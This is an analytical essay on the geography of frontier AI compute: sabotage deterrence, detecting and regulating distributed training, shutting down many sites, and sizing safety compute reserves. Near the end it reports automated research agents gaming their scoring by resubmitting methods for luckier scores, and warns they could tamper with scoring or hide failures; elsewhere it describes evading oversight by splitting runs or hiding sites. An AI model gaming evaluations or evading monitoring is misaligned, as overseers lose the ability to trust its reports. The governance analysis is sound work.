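Computer security is a harder problem for MAIM. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a system based on threats of sabotage largely requires security that keeps models away from criminals and terrorists but still lets states see and sabotage each other's projects. The range of security levels that would do both may be narrow. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid aiming for security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale.

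If a developer reached that level, rivals might have fewer options short of violence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that well-funded AI projects may become resistant to cyberattacks, partly because they can use many AIs to find and fix their own bugs. Rivals would then have to rely mainly on physical strikes, and threatening those is far more likely to lead to war than threatening cyberattacks.

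A single campus at security level 5 would be difficult to steal from or sabotage remotely but comparatively easy to bomb, so a frightened rival might go straight to a missile strike. Ten sites with ordinary security would be hard to bomb but easier to steal from and sabotage covertly. Wildeford and Delaney note that theft could help a rival keep up. A rival with a copy of the newest model would have less reason to attack, but a developer is unlikely to accept theft in exchange for a lower risk of attack, and criminals could exploit the same weaknesses.

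### Can rivals see a spread-out project?

MAIM requires states to notice a dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Delaney doubt they always will, since distributed computing or hidden data centres might let a developer work in relative secrecy. Even if states know about a project, they might not be able to tell how dangerous its model is, whereas a nuclear attack is usually much easier to recognise.

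*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two mistakes the United States could make. The United States might see China buying large numbers of chips and conclude that China was about to build superintelligence, when it was only expanding its cloud services. Or the United States might miss a new model design that needed far fewer chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many US officials and AI developers in January 2025, even though DeepSeek had not tried to hide a large data centre.

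Spreading compute makes it harder for governments to monitor each other's progress. Arnold counts at least a dozen US laboratories developing frontier models, some of them with several worksites. Foreign intelligence services would have to watch them all, and China's laboratories are probably even harder to penetrate than America's. If each government suspects that the other is close to a breakthrough and might attack, each has a reason to attack first.

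Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say MAIM at least encourages governments to talk, agree on inspections and start with limited responses. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But their remedy depends on the visibility that Arnold thinks will be missing, so it will help least where projects are easiest to hide.

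*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could eventually help inspectors check projects that need less centralisation or less compute. Arnold objects that the necessary tools do not exist and might arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that work done since *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an early but promising picture of how verification could function.

For the developer with 1 GW, the number of sites may matter less than whether it declares them. Ten 100 MW sites would be harder to spot from space than one large campus, but a rival would not have to search for sites the developer had announced. The rival would still have to work out what the sites were used for, as it would with a single large campus.

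### Can rivals stop it?

Even a visible project may be hard to stop once the developer has spread it out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere, and that decentralised training makes a project less dependent on any one place. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

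His figure fits an attack on a whole country's AI industry better than an attack on one developer. The developer with 1 GW has either one target or ten, depending on whether it spreads its compute. Even across the industry, a few campuses matter far more than the rest, and the five largest hold 28% of the power capacity in Epoch AI's database of 99 sites. A rival might decide that attacking those five was enough, at least until other developers linked their smaller sites.

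Technical advances could weaken MAIM over time. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, better chips and progress in distributed computing will eventually let developers move beyond today's frontier without big data centres. Sabotage could therefore slow AI development for a while but probably not stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim much more for MAIM, which they hope can prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states have a deterrence system they can verify.

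A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that states wanting to preserve their mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their compute centralised even after technology allowed them to spread it. Such an agreement would limit a developer's choice of layout for reasons unrelated to the developer's own costs or risks. States would also need some way to detect a secret second network.

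Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a reliable threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing an AI project. The state would lose the project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

A simple calculation shows when that reasoning holds. Suppose a state gains *G* if its bid for dominance succeeds. If its rivals stop the bid, the state ends up worse off by *C* than if it had never tried. If *q* is the chance that they stop it, the state expects to gain by trying whenever:

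(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *C*

To deter the bid, the rivals need *q* to be above *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the prize *G* is ten times the extra loss *C*, they need at least a 91% chance of stopping the project. If the two are equal, they need a chance above 50%.

Rehman and colleagues in effect argue that *C* is small. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that it could grow. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would face increasingly severe responses from its rivals. They believe no state that expected all this would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. They also argue that threats tied to the riskiest methods could push a determined state towards safer ones, so MAIM might be useful even if it failed to stop the project.

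Spreading compute lowers *q* for any given number of strikes. In the earlier example, two strikes on a single campus have a 96% chance of causing a six-month delay, which is above the 91% mark. Ten strikes across ten sites have only a 68% chance. Twenty strikes would be enough to reach the mark, but the developer's government may doubt that anyone would dare to launch that many.

### Where would rivals draw the line?

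A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, stresses that the approach needs a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect early enough to interrupt the work before something more dangerous appears. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a level is obvious, because a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

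Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies.

They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, thinks it could take only days or weeks. If he is right, rivals would have to act earlier and on weaker evidence.

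Attacking large campuses may also be a less effective way to enforce the proposed line than MAIM's supporters would like. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that large pretraining runs, if they are needed, could be relatively easy to sabotage. But automated researchers would spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, and a developer can do much of that work at separate sites without a fast network between them. A rival that destroyed the largest training cluster might delay the next model while thousands of automated researchers kept working elsewhere.

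Even a clear line may not make the threat of sabotage believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh the undoubted danger of nuclear war against a danger from superintelligence that it might not believe in. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will take AI more seriously as its military importance becomes clear, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

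Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that it will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work roughly as described. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and he treats them as largely independent, but they imply a substantial chance of attacks that fail to produce a settlement.

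### The case for dispersing and hiding

Some RAND analysts draw the opposite conclusion from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM would replace this with a constant threat to attack first. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure and adding spare capacity, so that neither side could expect a surprise attack to work. He would pair these measures with a formal US promise not to attack China's AI projects and with close monitoring of their progress.

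Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. Their strategy covers the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They want the United States to be able to withstand an attack and counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster without having to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

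Hendrycks and Khoja say that comparisons with MAD are misplaced because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. It is meant to stop a project before it becomes a threat, and they compare it to efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. On that view, a data centre that can survive an attack would worry everyone except its owner, who would find it reassuring.

The dispute is largely about how quickly AI will change the balance of power. Mazarr expects many small advances, arriving at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If so, a rival can tolerate data centres that it cannot destroy, because it has time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. In that case, a hidden and well-protected network would give a rival a strong reason to act before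 the network was finished.

Mazarr's advice also conflicts with another of his aims. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI progress, partly because fear and misjudgement could lead to war. If both countries hid their data centres, each would find it harder to track the other's progress. A developer that spread its compute over ten declared sites would gain much of the protection he wants without adding to the secrecy.

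## Can spread-out compute be watched and shut down?

A regulator can oversee ten declared sites of 100 MW about as well as one campus, though it needs more inspectors and more meters. Oversight becomes much harder when sites are small enough to pass for ordinary buildings and nobody has declared them. Stopping the developer's systems can take a single command in either layout, but with ten sites the command can fail in more places.

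### Why large sites are easy to oversee

Governments that want to regulate AI often start with compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Training needs physical equipment that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Laws can also refer to the amount of calculation as a number, which is harder to do with data or algorithms.

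The chips also come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership is fairly concentrated too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

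Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, mainly from this evidence, that outsiders can find most sites of 10 MW or more (about 10,000 H100 equivalents) if the owner isn't hiding them. They acknowledge that this figure is based on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country, which may be why Epoch AI has trouble finding sites below about 100 MW.

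Each of the developer's ten sites would have about 120,000 H100 equivalents, 12 times the size at which detection becomes difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner would struggle to hide a site of 100,000, although they cannot rule out hidden sites between 10,000 and 100,000.

An inspectorate's workload also depends on the number of sites. According to a 2023 estimate, the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Inspecting every data centre above 10 MW would therefore be a job of roughly the same size as the agency's, but inspecting every data centre above 0.1 MW would be a much larger one.

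### Thresholds on training runs and on clusters

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of cluster, above which legal or treaty duties apply. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations for a training run. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

These thresholds count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever the chips are. The developer's 100-day run would use about 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations, so it would pass the European threshold in under four hours and the Californian one in about a day and a half. Spreading the run over ten sites changes neither figure, so a known developer that trains across known sites keeps all its duties. Even one of the ten sites training alone would pass the European threshold in less than two days and the Californian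 one in 16 days.

Whether a cluster threshold applies, by contrast, depends on how the compute is divided among sites. In 2023 a US executive order required cloud companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the threshold corresponded to about 100,000 H100s. The developer's single campus would have been 12 times the threshold, but each of the ten sites would have exceeded it by only a fifth. Slightly smaller sites would have fallen below it, even if they were all training the same model.

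A regulator needs both kinds of threshold. A training-compute threshold determines which developers have duties, but it depends on what they report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute. A cluster threshold gives the regulator a list of places to check, and may reveal a developer that has reported nothing.

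*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for training thresholds to work. Dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Spread-out training weakens the first condition, and better algorithms weaken the second. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a limit on unmonitored clusters started at 10,000 H100 equivalents and had to fall at the same rate, it would reach about 1,100 after two years, well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

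Some proposed international agreements would start below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four specify thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025:

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Monitors or licenses clusters above |
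|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | About 1,000 H100s |

The last two cluster figures are converted from operations per second. All three are far too low to enforce by satellite alone. The cluster figures would hardly matter for the developer with 1 GW, because all four proposals would ban its planned run, whether on one site or ten.

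### How serious is the problem?

Kryś and colleagues worry that low-communication training will make it easier for customers to practice "compute structuring", dividing one run among several cloud companies so that no company sees a job large enough to report. The companies would have to share information to detect this, and Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider counts the chip-hours a customer uses and raises a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Someone would still have to add up the counts from different providers.

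That work would be useful even if nobody tried to evade the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, so a regulator may need records from more than one company even to check an honest declaration. A developer that owns all ten of its sites would be simpler to check.

Kryś and colleagues also expect spread-out training to make runs harder to detect and stop, but they think export controls will still matter. New training methods change how developers can combine chips without reducing the number they need, so the companies with the most chips will probably stay ahead.

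Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about spread-out training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even across many sites, they said. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who is renting large amounts of compute. According to the article, each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting the sites would require large, visible cable works.

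The argument about ownership has held up well, since Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the chips. The argument about cables is weaker now, because low-communication training might need only a pair of fibres in an existing cable. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning could remove some of the requirements that make training easy to monitor, because it needs fewer exchanges between chips.

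The two sides mostly have different actors in mind. Heim and Pilz are right about large companies, which have shareholders, suppliers and offices that a government can visit. Kryś and colleagues worry more about people who would not report a training run, and about volunteer networks with nobody in charge. Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware: Folding@home, a scientific computing project, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, though its calculations were very different from AI training. So far, volunteer-trained models are well below the legal compute thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold.

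*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could avoid oversight by spreading out their training hardware. It recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and compute of clusters.

### Registers and inspections

Searching for large buildings is not enough if a developer can join many small sites into one large cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend focusing on the chips. A government could record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it afterwards. They argue that this is more reliable than looking for secret data centres because so few companies make the chips.

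Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the time it took to reply would limit how far away it could be. If a reply came back within a millisecond, the chip would have to be within about 100 km of the server, since a signal in fibre needs 5 microseconds per kilometre in each direction. This method would spare inspectors many visits, but it needs chips with better protection against tampering.

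Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include registers of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors. Only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI also requires countries to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until that is safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the agreement.

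Under the draft, every cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would submit a register with the location, type and number of its chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would begin with clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day and reach those above 1,000 by the tenth. According to the commentary on the draft, however, registering the smallest clusters could take up to two years.

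Consolidation would let large data centres stay where they were and remain privately owned, so the developer could keep all ten sites if it accepted monitoring at each. Only small clusters would have to move, and their owners could keep using them remotely. But a country could not spread its chips across more sites than inspectors could monitor, and the coalition could order further consolidation.

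Scher and colleagues favour consolidation partly because it makes chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A developer worried about fires and missiles would want to avoid this vulnerability. A country that preferred to spread its chips might offer better on-chip controls in exchange, since Scher and colleagues think these could eventually allow monitoring without consolidation. They expect the necessary development to take two to five years.

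The agreement would have drawbacks even if it worked. Its designers say it would mean giving up some benefits of AI, might expose companies' secrets to inspectors, and includes powers that a government could misuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. A register and regular inspections would be a much smaller step and could help enforce ordinary safety laws as well as a ban.

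### Finding what nobody declared

A register helps authorities monitor only the chips it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall. However, if authorities tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to complete that search only once, when the agreement began.

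Data centres buy many specialised parts besides chips, so inspectors could use their suppliers' records as well as satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends these records, along with inspections and infrared images, but warns that underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites would be hard to detect with any such method. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection, audits, software and hardware as its four ways of checking developers.

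Whistleblowers could be more useful when a large company spreads its compute across several sites. Ten sites need more builders, technicians and managers than one campus, so more people would know if the company was hiding something. This advantage disappears at very small sites, which employ few people and attract little attention.

A government could also lower the size threshold above which a cluster needs monitoring. *The Closing Window* points out that this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive, and suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. A lower threshold would mostly burden universities and small companies, since a frontier developer's sites would far exceed any figure under discussion.

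### Telling training from other work

Inspectors who know about a site still need to find out what its chips are used for, because a data centre that serves users may hold the same hardware as one that trains models. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari cites a test in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measures such as power use and network traffic. The test assumed cooperative operators, and accuracy falls when a customer divides training among several providers.

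A power meter outside the operator's control would require less trust. But in April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raised false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham published false-alarm rates from simulated data that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

Kimpson and colleagues' method looks for a regular cycle in power use. In synchronous training, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange updates, and in the simulation this cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users produces no such cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In a real training run, the frequency drifts as chips overheat or one slow machine holds up the others, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The method therefore uses a tracking technique from sonar and gravitational-wave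 astronomy, which can follow a faint signal as its frequency changes.

Researchers simulated five-minute recordings of power use from data centres that were mainly training a model and others that were mainly serving users. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the other recordings. It needed at least two readings a second, which is slow enough for meters that inspectors could fit to an existing building's power supply.

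At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site that only served users would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Ten such sites would trigger about 29. An inspectorate would therefore have to combine many recordings before it acted.

The evidence also falls short of demonstrating a working system. Kimpson and colleagues did not have measurements from a real facility with many GPUs, and they chose some settings for the simulated user traffic themselves. The meter detects a regular cycle, so work other than training would also trigger it if it had a similar cycle.

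Spreading a training run over ten sites should not remove the rhythm that a meter detects, because the chips within each site normally exchange updates at every step, even with low-communication training. The regulator would need ten meters instead of one, a trivial expense beside $38 billion of compute. But a meter at one site could not show whether that site was training its own model or a tenth of a larger one. Because a threshold on training runs depends on the run's total compute, the regulator would also need the developer's records or data on traffic between the sites.

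Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could prevent joint training altogether by limiting the network connections of a group of chips, so that the chips could send out text for users but not the much larger updates that training requires. Their example is 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. A developer that wanted to pretrain across ten sites could not accept this limit, but one that trained on a single campus could accept it at all its serving sites.

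### Stopping every site

A developer might need to stop its systems because a model behaves dangerously, an intruder has entered the network, or a government orders a halt. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. There is little direct evidence on whether the technical means work faster at one site or across many, but the main differences are fairly clear.

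Distance adds almost no delay to a shutdown command, which takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km by fibre, and the same software can send it to every site. If the software fails or someone has tampered with it, the developer has to cut the power. An operator can do that from one point on a single campus, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, but with ten sites someone has to do it in ten places.

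Suppose the cut-off at each site has a 99% chance of working in time, independently of the others. The developer would then have a 99% chance of stopping everything on one campus but only a 90% chance across ten sites. A second, independent cut-off at each site, just as reliable, would raise these figures to 99.99% and 99.9%, so ten sites with two cut-offs each would be safer than one campus with one.

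When a cut-off fails, the developer with ten sites will usually have only a tenth of its chips still running, while the developer with one campus will have all of them. If the aim is to pause a training run, a cut-off across ten sites therefore fails more often but less badly. If the aim is to stop a model that is attacking other computers, the 90% figure matters more, because a single working copy could be enough to continue the attack.

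How the run handles failures also affects how easily it stops. A synchronous run that needs every site halts when any one of them shuts down, but Decoupled DiLoCo continues on whichever groups of chips remain. A developer that uses it should have a stop command that the software cannot handle as an ordinary fault, and should test that command on all ten sites at once.

Deciding to shut down may take longer than the shutdown itself. Cutting the power to a whole campus would interrupt every job there, including other customers' jobs if the campus is shared, as Colossus 2 is. Managers may hesitate to do that over an uncertain warning. With ten sites, they could shut down the suspicious one and keep the rest running while they investigated. But if several cloud companies own the sites, the developer may have to persuade each of them to act. It could avoid that delay by agreeing with them in advance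 on who may order a shutdown.

Shutting down the training sites will not stop copies of a model running elsewhere. If the model serves users from 20 other data centres, it must be switched off in each of those too, and the developer cannot control a stolen copy. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful model at scale still requires specialised chips, which are usually in large clusters that a government can find. They are more worried about fully decentralised networks, which would have no central operator who could order a halt.

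The number of sites would matter less if chips needed regular permission to keep working. Each chip would have an allowance of computation and would stop when it ran out, unless an authority renewed it. The authority could then stop ten sites as surely as one, without anyone having to reach them. Ansari classes this on-chip metering as needing further research, with 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough chips had it. It would also introduce a shared weakness, since a fault or an attack at the authority could shut down all ten sites together.

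## How much compute should be reserved for safety work, and do such reserves last?

The developer with 1 GW might need only a few per cent of its compute for safety work in an ordinary week, but nearly half on the day after a serious incident. A fixed reserve of 10% would be too large for the ordinary week and far too small after the incident. A reserve can also disappear before anyone needs it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling future AI systems, but people familiar with the work say the team responsible never got close to that amount.

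### Five forms of reserve

A developer can hold a safety reserve in at least five forms, and it can combine them:

| Form | What safety researchers get | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 10% of all chip time | Managers postpone the share or count other work as safety |
| Dedicated chips | 100 MW that nobody else may use | Managers reassign the chips when another team runs short |
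| Pre-emption right | First call on shared chips | Managers refuse to interrupt a training run |
| Contract for later capacity | An agreed amount of chip time on a future date | The supplier delivers late, or the developer sells the contract |
| Money held back | A fund to buy or rent compute | Prices rise, or the company spends the fund on something else |

Dedicated chips are available immediately, but they sit idle whenever safety researchers have too little work for them. A pre-emption right takes up almost no resources until someone uses it, and then it interrupts other work. The developer can reduce that disruption by always running some low-priority experiments, which are easier to stop than a large training run. Contracts and funds suit only work that can wait, so they help little in an emergency.

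### How compute becomes safety research

Safety researchers have long needed chips for experiments, but they may soon need many more because AI systems have begun to do some of the research. Much of this work so far has been on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance the strong model would otherwise lose by learning from the weak one. In five more days, the nine agents reached 97%, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production systems, it found no statistically significant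 improvement.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up one idea, and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then had about 30 minutes to train a model on one H200, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. A separate program tested the trained model and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

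The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

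Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. Their best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

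The work was also cheap. For one kind of misbehaviour, 150 attempts would take about 75 hours on one chip, or $450 at an assumed rent of $6 an hour. Running the five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would add $960. The total of about $1,400 excludes compute for testing and monitoring. It is close to the $1,200 that one human researcher would cost for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

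Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to a developer's real needs, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures come from Petri, the automated audit whose score Sonnet 5 was optimizing, so they may overstate how well its method works.

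### From seconds to months of chip time

The agents produced 1,601 methods in the August study. Each took half an hour to train, for a total of about 800 chip-hours. The developer's 100 MW reserve, with about 120,000 H100 equivalents, could do that much computing in 24 seconds.

However, most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. If each attempt on the developer's own 26-trillion-parameter model took 5,000 times as much compute, the same 1,601 attempts would occupy the whole reserve for about 33 hours.

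Harder problems could take much longer. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each attempt took three days instead of 30 minutes on the same number of chips, all 1,601 attempts would occupy the reserve for 200 days. So the compute needed for automated research depends much more on what the agents study than on how many there are.

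### How large a reserve might the developer need?

Research is only one use of the reserve. The developer also has to test models before release, monitor the agents it uses internally, and investigate incidents. The next table makes some rough assumptions about each:

| Use | Assumption | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 10,000 agents, each with one chip to run on and one for experiments | 17 MW |
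| Monitoring | 5% of the 300 MW that the company uses to run its own agents | 15 MW |
| Testing before release | 30,000 chips for two weeks | 25 MW |
| Investigating an incident | Rereading 30 days of agents' records in one day | 450 MW |

One chip per agent is a guess based on cost, since $4 an hour is roughly the price of renting an H100. The figure for incidents follows from the one for monitoring. If reading records as agents produce them takes 15 MW, reading 30 days of records in one day takes 30 times as much.

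On these assumptions, the developer would need 32 MW in an ordinary week and 57 MW before a release, both well below its 100 MW reserve. After an incident, rereading the records would take four and a half days on the reserve alone, even if all other safety work stopped, but about 11 hours if the developer had the right to pre-empt other work across the whole gigawatt. A small permanent reserve and a strong pre-emption right would therefore cover these needs better than a much larger set of dedicated chips.

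Automated research could change that. With 100,000 agents instead of 10,000, research alone would need 167 MW, and that demand would continue every week.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger reserve in 2024, when they called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If the developer used 600 MW for research, a third would be 200 MW. But research budgets also cover staff, so the developer could meet the target with less compute by hiring more safety staff.

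### Should a developer save compute for later?

If AI systems will soon do safety research much better than they do now, a developer might get more from its compute by waiting. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online essay, relays a claim that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before AI becomes extremely powerful. The essay expresses suspicion of this claim but acknowledges some logic in the reasoning.

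Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy in 2024, discussed a version of this plan in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026). Most of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for human researchers. She said that in a few years it might do better to spend most of it on AI systems that could do similar work. The funder might therefore keep billions of dollars ready for when AI starts to speed up its own development.

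The plan requires AI to become very useful for safety research some time before it becomes uncontrollable. Cotra would want that period to last at least six months or a year. If it lasted only days, the developer would have too little time to use its reserves. The first AI systems to speed up AI development might be poor at everything else, including safety research.

Extra chips cannot speed up every kind of work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gives the example of a deep theoretical problem that takes several insights, each building on the last. A hundred agents might find the first insight sooner, but they could not start on the second until they had it. Cotra also thinks people should start early on anything with a long lead time, such as physical infrastructure or an international agreement.

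The more basic objection is that the developer must be able to tell whether the later research is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could fail even if the AI researchers were not trying to sabotage anything. Much alignment research has no clear test of success and is hard for people to check, so AI researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then be confident in a model that was not safe.

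The August study does little to settle this, because its agents worked on problems with existing tests. It does suggest that the tests matter a great deal, since when agents tried to improve their score on a single test, their results did not carry over to others. Monitors also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these cases, but they warn that an agent trying harder to cheat could interfere with the scoring or hide its failed attempts.

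Suppose a developer saves all its safety compute for later, and there is a 30% chance that the later research will be sound enough to use. If it instead uses a fifth of that compute now on better tests and oversight, it will have 80% as much later. The early work would increase the expected amount of usable research if it raised the chance of success above 37.5%, because 80% of 37.5% is 30%. Better AI or cheaper chips would increase later output by the same proportion under both plans, so they would not change that threshold.

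The choice also depends on the kind of work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that developers can already automate human-designed processes for many safety tasks, with immediate benefits, but it is much more sceptical that current AI can automate research itself, including coming up with the ideas. A developer could therefore spend compute now on routine testing and monitoring, and save some for research that current systems do badly.

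### What waiting costs

Chips are a poor thing to stockpile because the price of compute falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly purchased AI chips improved by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). At that rate, the same compute costs 33% less after one year (26–40% across the interval) and 55% less after two.

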